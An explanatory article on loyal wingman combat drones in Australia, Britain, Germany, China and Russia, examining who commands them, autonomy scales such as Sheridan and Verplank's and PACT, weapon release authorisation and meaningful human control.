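# Autonomy and human control in loyal wingman drones of Australia, Europe, China and Russia

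## Loyal wingmen and the basic terms of human control

A loyal wingman is an uncrewed combat aircraft that flies missions with crewed aircraft and takes its tasks from a human controller. The controller may be the pilot of a nearby fighter, an operator aboard an airborne command aircraft or someone at a ground station. Software on the drone turns a task, such as protecting another aircraft, into decisions about flight, sensors and positioning. Engineers call this mission autonomy. Australia, Britain, Germany, China and Russia all have loyal wingman programmes, most of them for aircraft that can carry weapons. How much control a person has over the aircraft depends on who commands it, what it decides for itself, what it does when its radio link fails and who authorises it to fire.

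Americans and Australians mostly call loyal wingmen "collaborative combat aircraft", or CCA. Britain's Royal Air Force prefers "autonomous collaborative platform". The glossary of its *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, published in March 2024, lists "loyal wingman" as an "outdated term" for an autonomous aircraft that a crewed aircraft commands. The older phrase is a little narrow, since the person in charge need not be flying alongside, but it still appears in the press and in official statements.

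### How it differs from a Reaper and from a missile

The MQ-9 Reaper, the American drone that Britain flew for years over Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, is a remotely piloted aircraft. The Royal Air Force uses NATO's definition of that term, an aircraft controlled from a remote station by a pilot with the same training and certification as the pilot of a crewed aircraft. A pilot and a sensor operator on the ground fly the Reaper over a satellite link, point its cameras and fire its missiles. The controller of a loyal wingman gives it a job and leaves much of the flying to the software, so one person can direct several drones at once. A Reaper has an autopilot too, so the difference is one of degree.

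NATO defines an automated system as one that follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome. It defines an autonomous system as one that decides and acts towards a goal within set limits, and whose course of action may be unpredictable. A Reaper pilot knows what the aircraft will do next because the pilot has commanded it, while a wingman's controller knows the task and the limits but has to trust the software to choose the actions.

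The Royal Air Force's glossary expressly excludes cruise missiles from its definition of uncrewed systems, although they fly without a pilot and can navigate for hundreds of miles. The glossary doesn't explain the exclusion, but it makes sense where control is concerned, because launching a missile is ordinarily the decision to attack. A loyal wingman flies out, waits, carries separate weapons and can return with all of them, so somebody has to decide after launch whether to fire. The boundary is less clear for cheaper drones. Britain plans a drone named Storm Fire that flies up to 1,000 miles and destroys itself on its target, and for the purposes of control it is closer to a missile than to a wingman.

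### Why air forces want them

Air forces want loyal wingmen mainly because crewed fighters are so expensive that even rich countries own few of them, and modern air defences threaten those few. *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026), from JAPCC, NATO's air power centre in Germany, therefore recommends mixing costly crewed aircraft with "affordable mass". Breaking Defense's *Storm Fighter* (2026) lists the drones' possible jobs, including carrying extra missiles, jamming, reconnaissance and absorbing enemy missiles that might otherwise hit a crewed aircraft.

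In July 2026, the British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, described drones flying five at a time, 500 miles ahead of the Typhoon pilots controlling them, at a fifth of a Typhoon's price (*Defence Secretary Wes Streeting MP, keynote speech at AGF Defence Summit*). If that price is for each drone, a set of five would cost about as much as one Typhoon. Two years earlier, the Royal Air Force's strategy gave a more hopeful figure, an order of magnitude below the cost of crewed aircraft, although that figure also covered small throwaway drones. No one has yet paid either price for a British wingman.

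The low cost of these drones also affects how humans control them. The Royal Air Force sorts its drones into disposable, attritable and survivable tiers. An "attritable" aircraft should survive its mission, but commanders can accept its loss. They can send it where a Reaper would be too vulnerable, including places where the enemy jams radio links and nobody can steer it continuously. The strategy therefore calls for drones that carry out tasks "without continuous human control" and recognise targets with their own processors. JAPCC adds the aim of shorter "kill chains", meaning less time between finding a target and hitting it. Human approval takes some of that time, so this aim gives militaries a reason to loosen human control, which the wish for extra missiles does not.

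### The aircraft

Boeing developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat in Australia to escort and support crewed aircraft, and it is arguably the most mature of these programmes. It first flew in February 2021. By July 2026 the test fleet had flown about 230 hours over 200 sorties, with Australian service planned for 2028 (AIN, 2026). *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (Australian Department of Defence, 2025) describes a trial in which an MQ-28 worked with an E-7A radar aircraft and an F/A-18F fighter and destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. According to *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026), Australia has contracted for 18 aircraft: eight test aircraft, nine from the second production block, and the first of a larger version with internal weapons bays.

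Britain's CCA programme, StormFighter, is at a much earlier stage. The government announced the name in July 2026 for a drone to fly with the Typhoon, the F-35 and the future Tempest fighter, and has set aside £300 million to begin development (UK Government, 2026). TWZ's *UK Unveils Storm Fighter Loyal Wingman Program* reported that Britain had not yet chosen a design or contractor, and that it had cancelled an earlier attempt, Project Mosquito, in 2022. BAE Systems has since shown a demonstrator, Brontanax, which Janes (2026) expects the air force to fly in 2027. Ministers want StormFighter in operation by the end of the decade.

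StormShroud, also British, entered service in 2025. Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, describes it as a TEKEVER AR3 airframe with Leonardo's BriteStorm electronic warfare equipment, which jams and deceives enemy radars so that crewed jets are harder to shoot down.

Two of the European designs are competing for a place beside German fighters. Airbus's U740 Valkyrie combines the airframe of the XQ-58, made by the American company Kratos, with Airbus's MARS mission system (D'Urso, 2026, *Airbus and Kratos Fly Valkyrie Drone in Europe for the First Time*). *European U740 Variant Of The XQ-58A Valkyrie Has Flown* (Newdick, 2026) links it to Germany's hurry to field combat drones by 2029. According to Jansen (2026, *Kampdronen Valkyrie testet i europeisk luftrom*), it costs around 20 million euros apiece and made its first European flight on 29 September 2026, still without its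 "European brain". That flight is better evidence about the airframe than about the autonomy. Helsing, a German defence software company, unveiled its rival CA-1 Europa, a jet-powered combat drone, in September 2025 and planned a first flight for 2027.

China's GJ-11, from the state aircraft group AVIC, is a stealthy flying wing for strike and reconnaissance. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released footage of it flying with a J-20 fighter. China's FH-97A has appeared in public mainly at air shows. Its developer Feihong, part of the state space contractor CASC, presents it as a companion that scouts, jams and carries missiles for a crewed fighter. Russia's S-70 Okhotnik is a heavy strike drone that Sukhoi designed to work with the Su-57 fighter. It has flown as a prototype since 2019, and Russia lost one over eastern Ukraine in October 2024.

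### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a loyal wingman is guarding a radar aircraft and an unknown jet approaches. The radar aircraft, or an infrared sensor on the drone, *finds* the jet. Software combines successive detections into a *track* with a position, speed and heading. To *identify* the jet, the system sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, compares the jet's radar emissions with a stored library and checks its route against known traffic. This evidence can mislead because, for example, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will fail to answer the query, just as an enemy aircraft would.

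A person or machine must then *choose* which contact to attack, with which weapon and from which aircraft. A person with the necessary authority *authorises* the attack. The drone moves into position and *fires*. A missile such as the American AIM-120 switches on its own radar for the last part of its flight, and by then there is little chance of calling off the attack. Sensors and people *assess* the result, and if the jet is still flying, a second shot may be needed.

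A person can be involved at any of these steps. Software already does most of the finding and tracking in crewed fighters, and few people object. When identifying a target, an operator may examine the sensor data or see only a symbol that the software has labelled hostile. When the operator chooses a target, the software may show every contact, rank them, or suggest just one. Authorisation can cover a single shot or, in advance, any target of a certain kind within a certain area and time. An operator may also be able to abort the attack up to the moment of firing, if the link works.

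Because the steps depend on each other, the human's role is harder to judge than a diagram would suggest. A pilot might authorise an attack after studying the track and the identification, or after seeing only a box marked "hostile" and having four seconds to respond. The pilot authorises the shot in both cases, but in the second the software has largely made the decision.

Lawyers and diplomats call some of the steps critical functions, which now usually means selecting a target and applying force to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) established the term in the debate. Its 2014 wording, quoted in the Australian Army article *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, also included acquiring and tracking targets. The same article points out that ordinary drones fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because a human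 operator targets and fires remotely. Whether a loyal wingman also falls outside the definition depends on which functions its controller performs, not just on whether it has one.

Three phrases, familiar from the work of Human Rights Watch, describe the possible arrangements. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves, so the drone in the example above holds its missile until the pilot says yes. With a human on the loop, the system can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the drone shoots unless the pilot says no in time. With a human out of the loop, the drone selects and attacks targets with no person approving or supervising. The same aircraft could work in all three ways, depending on its settings and orders, so it is safer to apply the phrases to a function than to an aircraft. Some militaries also grade autonomy on numbered scales.

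Custody and release authorisation are easy to confuse. Custody is formal responsibility for the drone at a given moment, and one controller can hand it to another. Release authorisation is the human decision that permits the drone to fire a weapon. An operator aboard the radar aircraft might have custody during the patrol and pass it to a fighter pilot as the unknown jet comes closer, while a commander elsewhere keeps the power to authorise a shot. A pilot who is said to "control" a wingman may therefore only be able to steer it.

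### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about exactly what it requires.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons. The group began using it in 2013, and it had become a major theme by May 2014, when states held their first meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. Article 36 did not insist on the word "meaningful" and accepted that "appropriate" or "necessary" might express much the same idea. It was firmer about what the control should cover, and in its *Statement to session on 'way ahead'*, delivered in Geneva in April 2015, it asked for meaningful human control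 over "every individual attack". This is demanding for a loyal wingman, because a single order to defend an area for an hour could lead to several attacks.

### What outsiders can know

Public evidence about these aircraft consists of official statements, company releases, reports of trials and some leaked or captured material. Each has weaknesses. Ministers are defending budgets and companies are selling aircraft, and accounts can differ even on simple facts. DE&S's procurement notice *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Tranche 2* (2025) records that the British defence ministry announced StormShroud's delivery into service in May 2025. In July 2026, TWZ wrote that it would enter service later in 2026. The official notice is the better authority, though "delivery into service" may well be loose enough for both accounts to be correct.

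Trials provide stronger but still limited evidence. Newdick and Rogoway reported on 1 December 2026 that an MQ-28 had released a bomb at the US Navy's Point Mugu range in California. The drone flew itself to a release position, and a Boeing operator on the ground then authorised the engagement. A Boeing executive said that the work kept "humans firmly in control". But Boeing did not disclose the date, the type of target or the specific release conditions, and its video showed an inert bomb. The test shows that a person approved the release, but there is no public information on how much that person knew about the target or how long they had to think.

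Most of the material that would answer such questions is secret. Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may open fire, would show who can authorise a shot and whether that authority can cover several targets at once. The mission software would show whether the drone can fire without approval and what it does if the link fails after approval arrives. Governments have good military reasons for withholding both, because an enemy could exploit them. Even general guidance can be hard to get. JAPCC released a summary of its roadmap, with governance and ethics among the headings, but withheld the full text from the public.

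The gaps are also larger for China and Russia. Australia and Britain publish strategies, speeches and contract notices, whereas much of what outsiders know about Chinese and Russian drones comes from parades, state television, satellite images and, in the Okhotnik's case, wreckage. A photograph of a GJ-11 beside a J-20 shows that the two can fly together, but not whether anyone in the fighter was commanding the drone.

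## Scales of autonomy and what they leave out

Engineers graded machines by how much they did without a person long before anyone proposed a loyal wingman. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. A person does the whole job at level 1, while at level 10 the computer does it and may not report the result. Later papers usually reprint a shortened list, which the table paraphrases and applies to a drone with a missile.

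| Level | What the computer does | With a missile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A person finds the target and fires |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every contact within range, and a person picks one and fires |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three likely targets, and a person picks one and fires |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen highlights one target, and a person decides whether to fire |
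| 5 | Acts if a person approves | The drone fires after a yes |
| 6 | Acts unless a person objects in time | The drone fires after a short delay unless it receives a no |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | The drone fires and tells the controller |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | The drone fires, and the controller has to ask what happened |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if the software judges it necessary | The drone fires, and the controller may hear about it |
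| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The drone fires, and the controller has no part in it |

For a weapon, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most because it removes the need for human consent, moving the human from in the loop to on the loop. From level 7 upwards, any report reaches the controller too late to stop the shot. The levels are ranked in order, but the distances between them are very unequal. The step from 8 to 9, for example, only changes who decides when the controller gets a report.

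Level 6 also covers a wide range of situations. In the 1978 version, the person learns of the machine's plan in plenty of time to stop it, whereas in the shortened list the person has only a restricted time. That difference may be harmless when a mechanical arm is moving slowly along the seabed, but in air combat a system could give the person two seconds and still be classed as level 6.

### A separate rating for each function

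Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the idea of levels but stopped applying one level to a whole machine. They divided its work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. In an air engagement, searching with radar is acquisition, identifying the contact is analysis, choosing the target and weapon is the decision, and launching the missile is the action. A wingman might search and identify almost alone but still need a person for the decision and the launch.

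Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge a level of automation first by its effect on human performance, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a bad decision. Automation changes people's work as well as removing some of it, and it can add coordination work. For example, a pilot who no longer has to steer four drones must still keep track of what all four are doing.

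Rating each function separately can still overstate human control, because the functions depend on each other. Suppose the software finds twenty contacts, discards seventeen and shows the controller three. The decision would be rated at level 3, which sounds cautious, even if the software had mistaken an airliner for a bomber and the controller were choosing from a list that was already wrong.

*Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), from the Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, presents a version for combat aircraft. It rates three groups of functions from 1 to 5: core flight (flying and navigating), the mission, and teaming with other aircraft. This suits a loyal wingman better than a scale for undersea robots does, but the mission group includes both sensor management and weapon release. A drone that runs its own radar but never fires without approval would be hard to give a single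 mission rating. The two functions need separate ratings because a person may be willing to delegate control of the radar but not the release of weapons.

### Levels that change during a flight

A setting that suits one minute of a flight may be wrong in the next. British researchers worked on this problem for fast-jet pilots in a defence ministry project called the Cognitive Cockpit. Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* (2002), describe the resulting scheme, PACT, which stands for pilot authorisation and control of tasks. It has six settings, numbered 0 to 5:

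- 0, commanded: the pilot does the task and the computer does nothing.
- 1, at call: the computer gives advice if the pilot asks for it.
- 2, advisory: the computer gives advice without waiting for a request.
- 3, in support: the computer gives advice and acts on it if the pilot authorises the action.
- 4, direct support: the computer acts unless the pilot revokes the action.
- 5, automatic: the computer does the task and the pilot can interrupt.

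On the PACT scale, the change from acting only with human approval to acting unless a human objects comes between levels 3 and 4. A "level 5" weapon would therefore wait for approval on Sheridan and Verplank's scale but fire on its own under PACT. The public learns very little when an official or company quotes a level without naming the scale.

The pilot assigns each task a setting, mostly before take-off, through what Taylor and colleagues call contracts, a term they borrowed from air defence crews. In flight the pilot can change a setting by voice, touch screen or buttons on the throttle and stick, and the software can also change it under rules the pilot has already accepted. For example, the task for chaff, the reflective material that aircraft release to confuse enemy radar, starts at 5, fully automatic. If less than 30% of the chaff remains, the setting may drop to 4, 2 or 0, but not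 to 3 or 1. The drop is probably allowed because a pilot wants more say over something that is running out.

Rules can also raise a function's autonomy setting. In spatial disorientation, pilots lose their sense of which way the aircraft is moving. When a pilot knows this is happening but cannot recover, Taylor and colleagues propose raising flight recovery from 3 to 4. The aircraft then acts unless the pilot objects, instead of waiting for approval, at a time when the pilot is least able to approve or object. This is sensible when the alternative is hitting the ground. It would be much harder to defend for launching a missile, but their proposal covers only flight recovery, collision avoidance, replanning and defensive measures such as jamming and chaff.

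Under PACT, a person can keep formal authority but exercise most of it before the flight. This matters more as one person takes on more aircraft. *QinetiQ successfully demonstrates UAV autonomy* (2007) reports flight trials, funded by the same ministry, of a system that let a pilot fly a Tornado jet while directing up to four uncrewed aircraft. A BAC 1-11 airliner stood in for a drone. A pilot managing five aircraft cannot approve every turn each one makes, so they must authorise some tasks in advance, and the difficulty is deciding which ones.

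### NATO's levels of access

NATO's STANAG 4586 sets five levels of control over a drone, which are easily mistaken for levels of autonomy. The standard lets one country's control station work with another country's drone. According to Defense Update's *STANAG 4586*, NATO ratified it in 2002. At level 1 the controller receives the drone's data indirectly, and at level 2 directly from the drone. Level 3 adds control of the payload, such as a camera. Level 4 adds control of the aircraft itself, except for launch and recovery, which level 5 includes.

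These levels measure what a controller may operate, not how independent the drone is. In Reaper operations, a crew near the runway has usually handled take-off and landing, while a crew thousands of miles away flew the rest of the mission. The runway crew would be at level 5 and the distant crew at level 4, although the aircraft's software is the same throughout. A drone that flies itself for hours could have a controller at level 2, who receives its pictures but cannot control anything.

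The NATO levels do help to describe cases where several people have some power over the same drone, which Sheridan and Verplank's scale omits. NATO's draft third edition of the standard assumes that at levels 3 to 5 the person operating the aircraft or its payload comes from outside the unit responsible for it. A fighter pilot who borrows a drone from a squadron on the ground is in a similar position. But the levels do not cover release authorisation, which a pilot with level 4 access may not have.

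### Why one number misleads

Take two imaginary drones and rate each on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for flight and for weapon release. Drone A flies at level 9 and releases weapons at level 3. Drone B does both at level 6. The average is 6 for each:

(9 + 3) / 2 = 6 and (6 + 6) / 2 = 6

Drone A chooses where to fly within its task and seldom reports, but a person must choose a target from its short list and fire. Drone B announces each manoeuvre and each shot, then goes ahead unless somebody objects, so unlike drone A, it fires even if the controller is busy with something else.

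Combining the numbers another way would not help. Drone A is more autonomous if the two are ranked by their highest level, but drone B is if they are ranked by their lowest. Averaging has the further fault of treating ranks as quantities, as if six extra levels of freedom in flight could offset the loss of a human decision to fire. The useful figure is the level for weapon release, which no combined score shows.

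If jamming cuts the radio link, Drone A cannot receive a choice of target, so it holds its missile. Drone B can no longer receive a veto. Unless its designers have programmed it to hold fire without a link, it will shoot as if it were at level 7 or above, so its level 6 rating applies only while the radio works.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) made a broader case against such ratings. The Board, which advises the US defense secretary, had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels and found them "counter-productive" for designers because the levels direct attention to the computer, when performance depends on how the computer and its operator work together. The levels also suggest that a type of aircraft can stay at one level for a whole mission, but a system can be at several levels at once, since some functions may need a person's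 approval while the computer handles others.

The Board thought that American forces used too little autonomy, and it wanted more automatic landing, route planning and return to base after a lost link. Its criticism is more persuasive because it had no reason to make autonomous aircraft look dangerous. It also warned that careless automation creates new ways to fail, and it linked these to deaths from friendly fire, citing research on the Patriot air defence missile among other work.

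Instead of levels, the Board proposed examining three aspects of a design. The first is the chain of people involved, from the operator of a single vehicle to the mission commander. The second is how the division of work between people and computers changes over a mission. The third is the trade-offs the designers made, since software that gives precise results in familiar conditions may be brittle in unfamiliar ones. This framework is a better guide to building a drone than a number, but completing it requires far more information than is public for most loyal wingmen.

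Researchers disagree about how much of the older approach to keep. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the model he had helped create against the engineer David Kaber, who doubted its usefulness in design. Jamieson and Skraaning largely sided with Kaber and agreed that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. For weapons, the levels seem worth keeping as long as each one applies to a single function. The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters, but we can't tell from a pilot having a veto whether the pilot will notice the warning and use it.

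### Four questions in place of a score

Sheridan and Verplank's scale has one person and one computer, whereas a wingman may have several possible controllers. A description of who commands the drone has to identify who has custody of it, how many other aircraft that person is handling and who can overrule them.

The question of what the drone decides for itself needs an answer for each function, including target identification, where software can narrow a person's choices before the person sees them. PACT shows that it also matters who can change the settings during a flight and whether the software can change them under a rule.

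*What does the drone do without a link?* If the controller is watching and objects to every shot, drones A and B both hold fire until the link fails. After that, one still holds fire and the other might fire. What a drone does then depends on how its designers programmed it and what permissions the controller gave before contact was lost.

Level 5 requires approval to fire but does not specify who gives it, what that person has seen or how many shots one approval covers.

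The answers affect each other. A rule that a person must approve every attack is much weaker if a drone can lose its link and still act on an approval someone gave half an hour earlier.

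## Who commands the drone

A loyal wingman can have several controllers in one flight. AuManufacturing's *First RAAF pilot trains on Ghost Bat UAS* describes the sequence Boeing intends for the MQ-28. A launch and recovery operator on the ground oversees take-off, then hands the drone to the crew of an aircraft such as an E-7A, F-35A or F/A-18F. The crew gives the drone a task and afterwards hands it back for landing. Control therefore changes at least twice on an ordinary mission, and more often if the first crewed aircraft has to leave for fuel.

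Handovers are a known weak point of drone operations. In April 2006 an American border patrol Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after control was transferred between two consoles in the same ground station. The pilot's console had frozen, and the pilot switched to the one beside it without first matching the lever positions. One lever on the second console was set to cut off fuel, so the engine stopped.

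A controller taking over a wingman has fewer levers to match but has to know what permissions the previous controller gave. Suppose a ground operator has cleared the drone to jam any radar it meets. The fighter pilot who takes over may inherit that permission without knowing it, or may wrongly assume that it still holds. It is unclear from public accounts of the MQ-28 whether permissions carry over to the new controller.

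### On the ground

Controllers on the ground have the most space and are least exposed to enemy fighters. Several people can share the work on large screens, change shifts and ask an intelligence officer or a lawyer for advice. But they see only what the drone and other aircraft send them.

Operators' orders can be quite basic. Wing Commander Phil Parsons, the first Australian air force pilot to train on the MQ-28, monitored it as it carried out commands to climb, descend, change speed or fly to a waypoint. These commands are closer to remote piloting than to an order such as "protect this aircraft", but flight testers need exact manoeuvres. Newdick and Rogoway reported that a ground operator also authorised the MQ-28's bomb release in California.

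The main weakness of a ground station is distance. If the drone is over the horizon, orders have to travel through a satellite or another aircraft, which adds delay and gives an enemy more to jam. The station also needs a working base. An American officer who supported MQ-28 flights from the Pacific island of Rota in 2026 said that the ground control unit needed power, the power supply needed fuel, and the operators needed communications to plan (Tran, in *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026*). An attack on the fuel could disable the station without damaging the drone. A second station could take over only if it already had a link to the drone and the authority to command it.

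### In a radar aircraft

The E-7A Wedgetail is a converted Boeing 737 with a large radar on its back. Its crew already track aircraft and direct fighters, so directing drones is a fairly natural addition. Their consoles show a picture covering hundreds of kilometres, drawn from their own radar and data from other aircraft.

Australia has tested this arrangement and announced the result in June 2025. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025), a single operator aboard an E-7A took control of two MQ-28s at Woomera, in South Australia, for a mission against "an airborne target". The target was digital, as the military news site Sandboxx reported, but the department omitted this. Trevithick (2025), in *MQ-28 Ghost Bats Controlled From E-7 Wedgetail In Loyal Wingman Test*, adds that a third, simulated drone took part.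 The operator had the drones fly ahead of the E-7A to protect it. Boeing wrote the software with Australian and American government laboratories.

The test is good evidence that one person in the air can take custody of two real drones and give them a joint task. It is much weaker evidence about workload, because the public accounts don't record how many orders the operator gave or whether the operator had other work at the time. In a war, the same person might also be tracking enemy aircraft and talking to fighter pilots. Boeing also did not disclose the ranges or the simulated weapons. Its programme director, Glen Ferguson, called the test a first step towards building partners' software and communications "natively" into the E-7A, which suggests that the crew used equipment added for the trial.

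The E-7A radar aircraft kept its role when the MQ-28 fired a missile that December. The aircraft took off from separate places, and once the drone was airborne, an E-7A operator took custody of it, rather than the pilot of the F/A-18F flying in formation with it (Boeing (2025)).

Australia has only six E-7As, and they are large, slow and easy to detect because their radar transmits. Losing one could deprive several drones of their controller and part of the radar picture they rely on. If another E-7A or a ground station can't take over quickly, the drones have to follow whatever their designers programmed for a lost link.

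### In a fighter

A fighter pilot sees the fight up close. The aircraft's radar and infrared sensors show what is nearby, and data links add what other aircraft can see. The pilot can also reach the drone over a short, direct link that is harder to jam than a satellite connection. But the pilot works in a small cockpit, is already flying and perhaps fighting, and can spare only a few seconds at a time. Suitable orders are therefore short ones from a menu, such as "search there", "jam that radar" or "come back to me".

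The Americans have gone furthest in testing command from a fighter cockpit. Army Recognition reports that an F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20 Avenger drone in flight over Nevada. The F-22 has only one seat, so the pilot was also flying the fighter. An F-35 pilot has commanded an MQ-20 too, but Army Recognition notes that the F-35 was on the ground. The pilot's tablet controls avoid the slow work of rebuilding a cockpit, but they add another screen to look at.

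A second crew member can watch the drones while the pilot flies. The F-15EX, a new American version of the F-15, has a rear cockpit with a large display that its user can rearrange. Major Joshua Judy, who flies in that seat, said the air force was still considering whether the rear-seat job should include command and control, battle management or a mixture (Newdick (2026), in *F-15EX And Ghost Bat Team Up Over Pacific During Valiant Shield*).

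A second person in the fighter can give the drones more attention but can't serve as a backup if an enemy missile destroys the fighter, because both people would be lost. Fighters are also more likely than radar aircraft to be in danger. An air force that gives fighters control of the drones therefore needs another controller ready to take over, perhaps the wingman in the next crewed aircraft.

### Valiant Shield 2026

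Exercise Valiant Shield, a large American-led exercise in the western Pacific, offered a chance to try several of these command positions at once. The MQ-28 flew in it in June 2026 from Rota, in the Northern Mariana Islands. Before it began, Pacific Air Forces said in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* that the drone would fly offensive and defensive air combat missions alongside crewed fighters, with a human in the loop for "all critical decisions".

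Photographs show the drone flying beside an F-15EX, and Boeing (2026) listed F-35s, an E-3 and an E-2D among the other aircraft it flew with. The E-3 and E-2D are radar aircraft whose crews direct fighters, so they would be obvious candidates to control a drone, but Boeing did not claim that any of the aircraft had done so. Newdick found no information on whether the F-15EX even had a link to the drone, and allowed that the two might have flown together for a photograph. D'Urso (2026), in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*, thought the fighter could have controlled the drone because American fighters had controlled others. The public evidence is clearest for control from the ground. Tran describes a ground control unit and MQ-28 operators on Rota, and the exercise planners seem to have been at least as interested in operating the drone from a remote island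 as in who commanded it in the air.

Australia and the United States would like to share these drones. In *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S*, Trimble (2026) reports Ferguson's statement that fighter pilots from the two countries could take turns commanding the same MQ-28 because both air forces use common software interfaces.

The legal and military side is less advanced. General Kevin Schneider, who commands the American air force in the Pacific, said in July 2026 that the two air forces could start to look at command arrangements and "authorities" once their joint testing had developed further (Trevithick (2026), in *Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fighter Drones Could Be Commanded By U.S. Pilots*). Australia has set a precedent by signing an agreement that lets American pilots fly its F-35s, but those pilots are aboard the aircraft. If an American pilot commands an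 Australian drone while an Australian E-7A crew has custody, somebody has to decide beforehand whose orders prevail and which country's rules apply.

### China's J-20S and GJ-11

China has built a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, the J-20S, and Chinese commentators describe the second crew member as a drone controller. Wei Dongxu, a defence expert in Beijing, told state television that the person in the back seat would order the drones to attack while the other pilot concentrated on flying (South China Morning Post's *Drones to become ‘loyal wingmen’ for China’s advanced J-20 stealth fighter jets*). In 2022 state television showed a graphic of a J-20S with three GJ-11 drones.

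Song Zhongping, a military commentator, cited the manufacturer, AVIC, as saying that the J-20S could guide drones to carry out strikes (19FortyFive). A manufacturer's statement would be stronger evidence than a television graphic, but it does not establish that anyone has tried this. Another Chinese expert, Fu Qianshao, spoke conditionally about what the aircraft would deserve to be called "if it does have the ability to command loyal wingmen" (DefenseMirror's *China Debuts “World’s First” Twin Seater Stealth Jet, J-20S*).

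The GJ-11 footage of November 2025 shows real aircraft, but the J-20 in it was the ordinary single-seat version. The third aircraft in the formation was a J-16D, a two-seat electronic warfare fighter. (CGTN's *PLA Air Force unveils GJ-11 stealth drone in 76th anniversary film* (2025) says there were two J-20s.) The drone flew in front. On the soundtrack, a controller tells the J-20 pilot that the drone has arrived at "position 6", and the pilot answers that cooperation with it is established.

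This could be a handover of control from a ground station or radar aircraft to the fighter. It could equally mean that the drone had joined the formation while someone else still controlled it. The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025) makes the same point and notes that the aircraft only fly in formation. One of its captions says the film shows a single-seat J-20 controlling drones, but the film does not establish this. The dialogue comes from a promotional film, so it may not have been recorded during the flight.

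China has therefore publicly demonstrated only formation flight. The claim that it has chosen the J-20S as a control aircraft comes from commentators and, at second hand, the manufacturer. Outside analysts had already inferred something similar. TWZ's *China's Stealthy GJ-11 'Mysterious Dragon' Soars Out Of The Shadows* names both the J-16 and the two-seat J-20 as likely controllers. That inference is reasonable, since a second seat is expensive in a stealth fighter and China must have a reason for including one, but the second crew member could also manage jamming or coordinate other crewed fighters.

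### Russia's S-70 and Su-57

Russia showed a joint flight six years before China did. In September 2019 the Russian defence ministry released video of an S-70 Okhotnik flying with a Su-57 fighter. According to the ministry, the flight lasted more than 30 minutes and the drone flew in an automated mode. The flight's stated purpose was to extend the fighter's radar coverage and find targets for long-range weapons, so that the Su-57 could stay outside enemy air defences.

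That describes an exchange of data but not necessarily a chain of command. A drone can send a fighter its radar picture while following a preprogrammed route or taking orders from the ground. The ministry said that an operator had controlled the S-70 on its first flight, a month earlier, but did not make clear whether the Su-57 pilot took over that job in September. The Su-57 has one seat, but a Russian patent published in 2023 describes a two-seat version that could serve as an airborne command post for drones, which suggests that its designers saw the pilot's workload as a problem. However, a patent is an even earlier stage of development than a prototype. A Su-57 was nearby when Russia lost an S-70 over Ukraine in 2024, so the two aircraft have also been paired outside the test range.

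### Eurofighter, Gripen and Typhoon

In 2018 the European company Airbus tested five small Do-DT25 target drones over the Baltic, directed by a commander aboard a crewed aircraft. That is more drones than the Australian E-7A operator directed, but target drones are much simpler than an MQ-28, and the crewed aircraft was not a fighter in combat.

The other arrangements are mostly still plans. When Airbus displayed a full-size model of a wingman in Berlin in 2024, it said the pilot of a fighter such as the Eurofighter would command it. Germany's two-seat Eurofighters could carry a dedicated drone controller. The Valkyrie's European flight in September 2026 did not test any of this, because the drone was still flying without its Airbus mission system. Saab says the second crew member in its two-seat Gripen F could take on specialist jobs, and directing drones would be an obvious one. But Sweden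 has ordered the single-seat Gripen E, so a Swedish pilot might have to direct drones alone.

The British plan is the most demanding. The pilot of a single-seat front-line Typhoon is supposed to direct five drones from 500 miles away. Fast data links use radio waves that travel in roughly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks a direct link between two aircraft at 40,000 feet when they are more than about 560 miles apart. A drone 500 miles ahead would be close to that limit and would lose the link if it descended to avoid radar. The pilot would then need a satellite or a relay aircraft, and would lose the advantage of a short direct link.

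### How many drones one person can direct

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a simple way to estimate this in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). They called the result fan-out, the number of similar robots one person can run at the same time:

FO = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to get the robot working properly again.

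Suppose a drone can go 120 seconds without attention and each interaction takes 40 seconds. The controller spends 40 seconds on the first drone, which is then fine for two minutes. In those two minutes there is time for three more drones at 40 seconds each, and the controller returns to the first just as it needs help:

FO = 120/40 + 1 = 4

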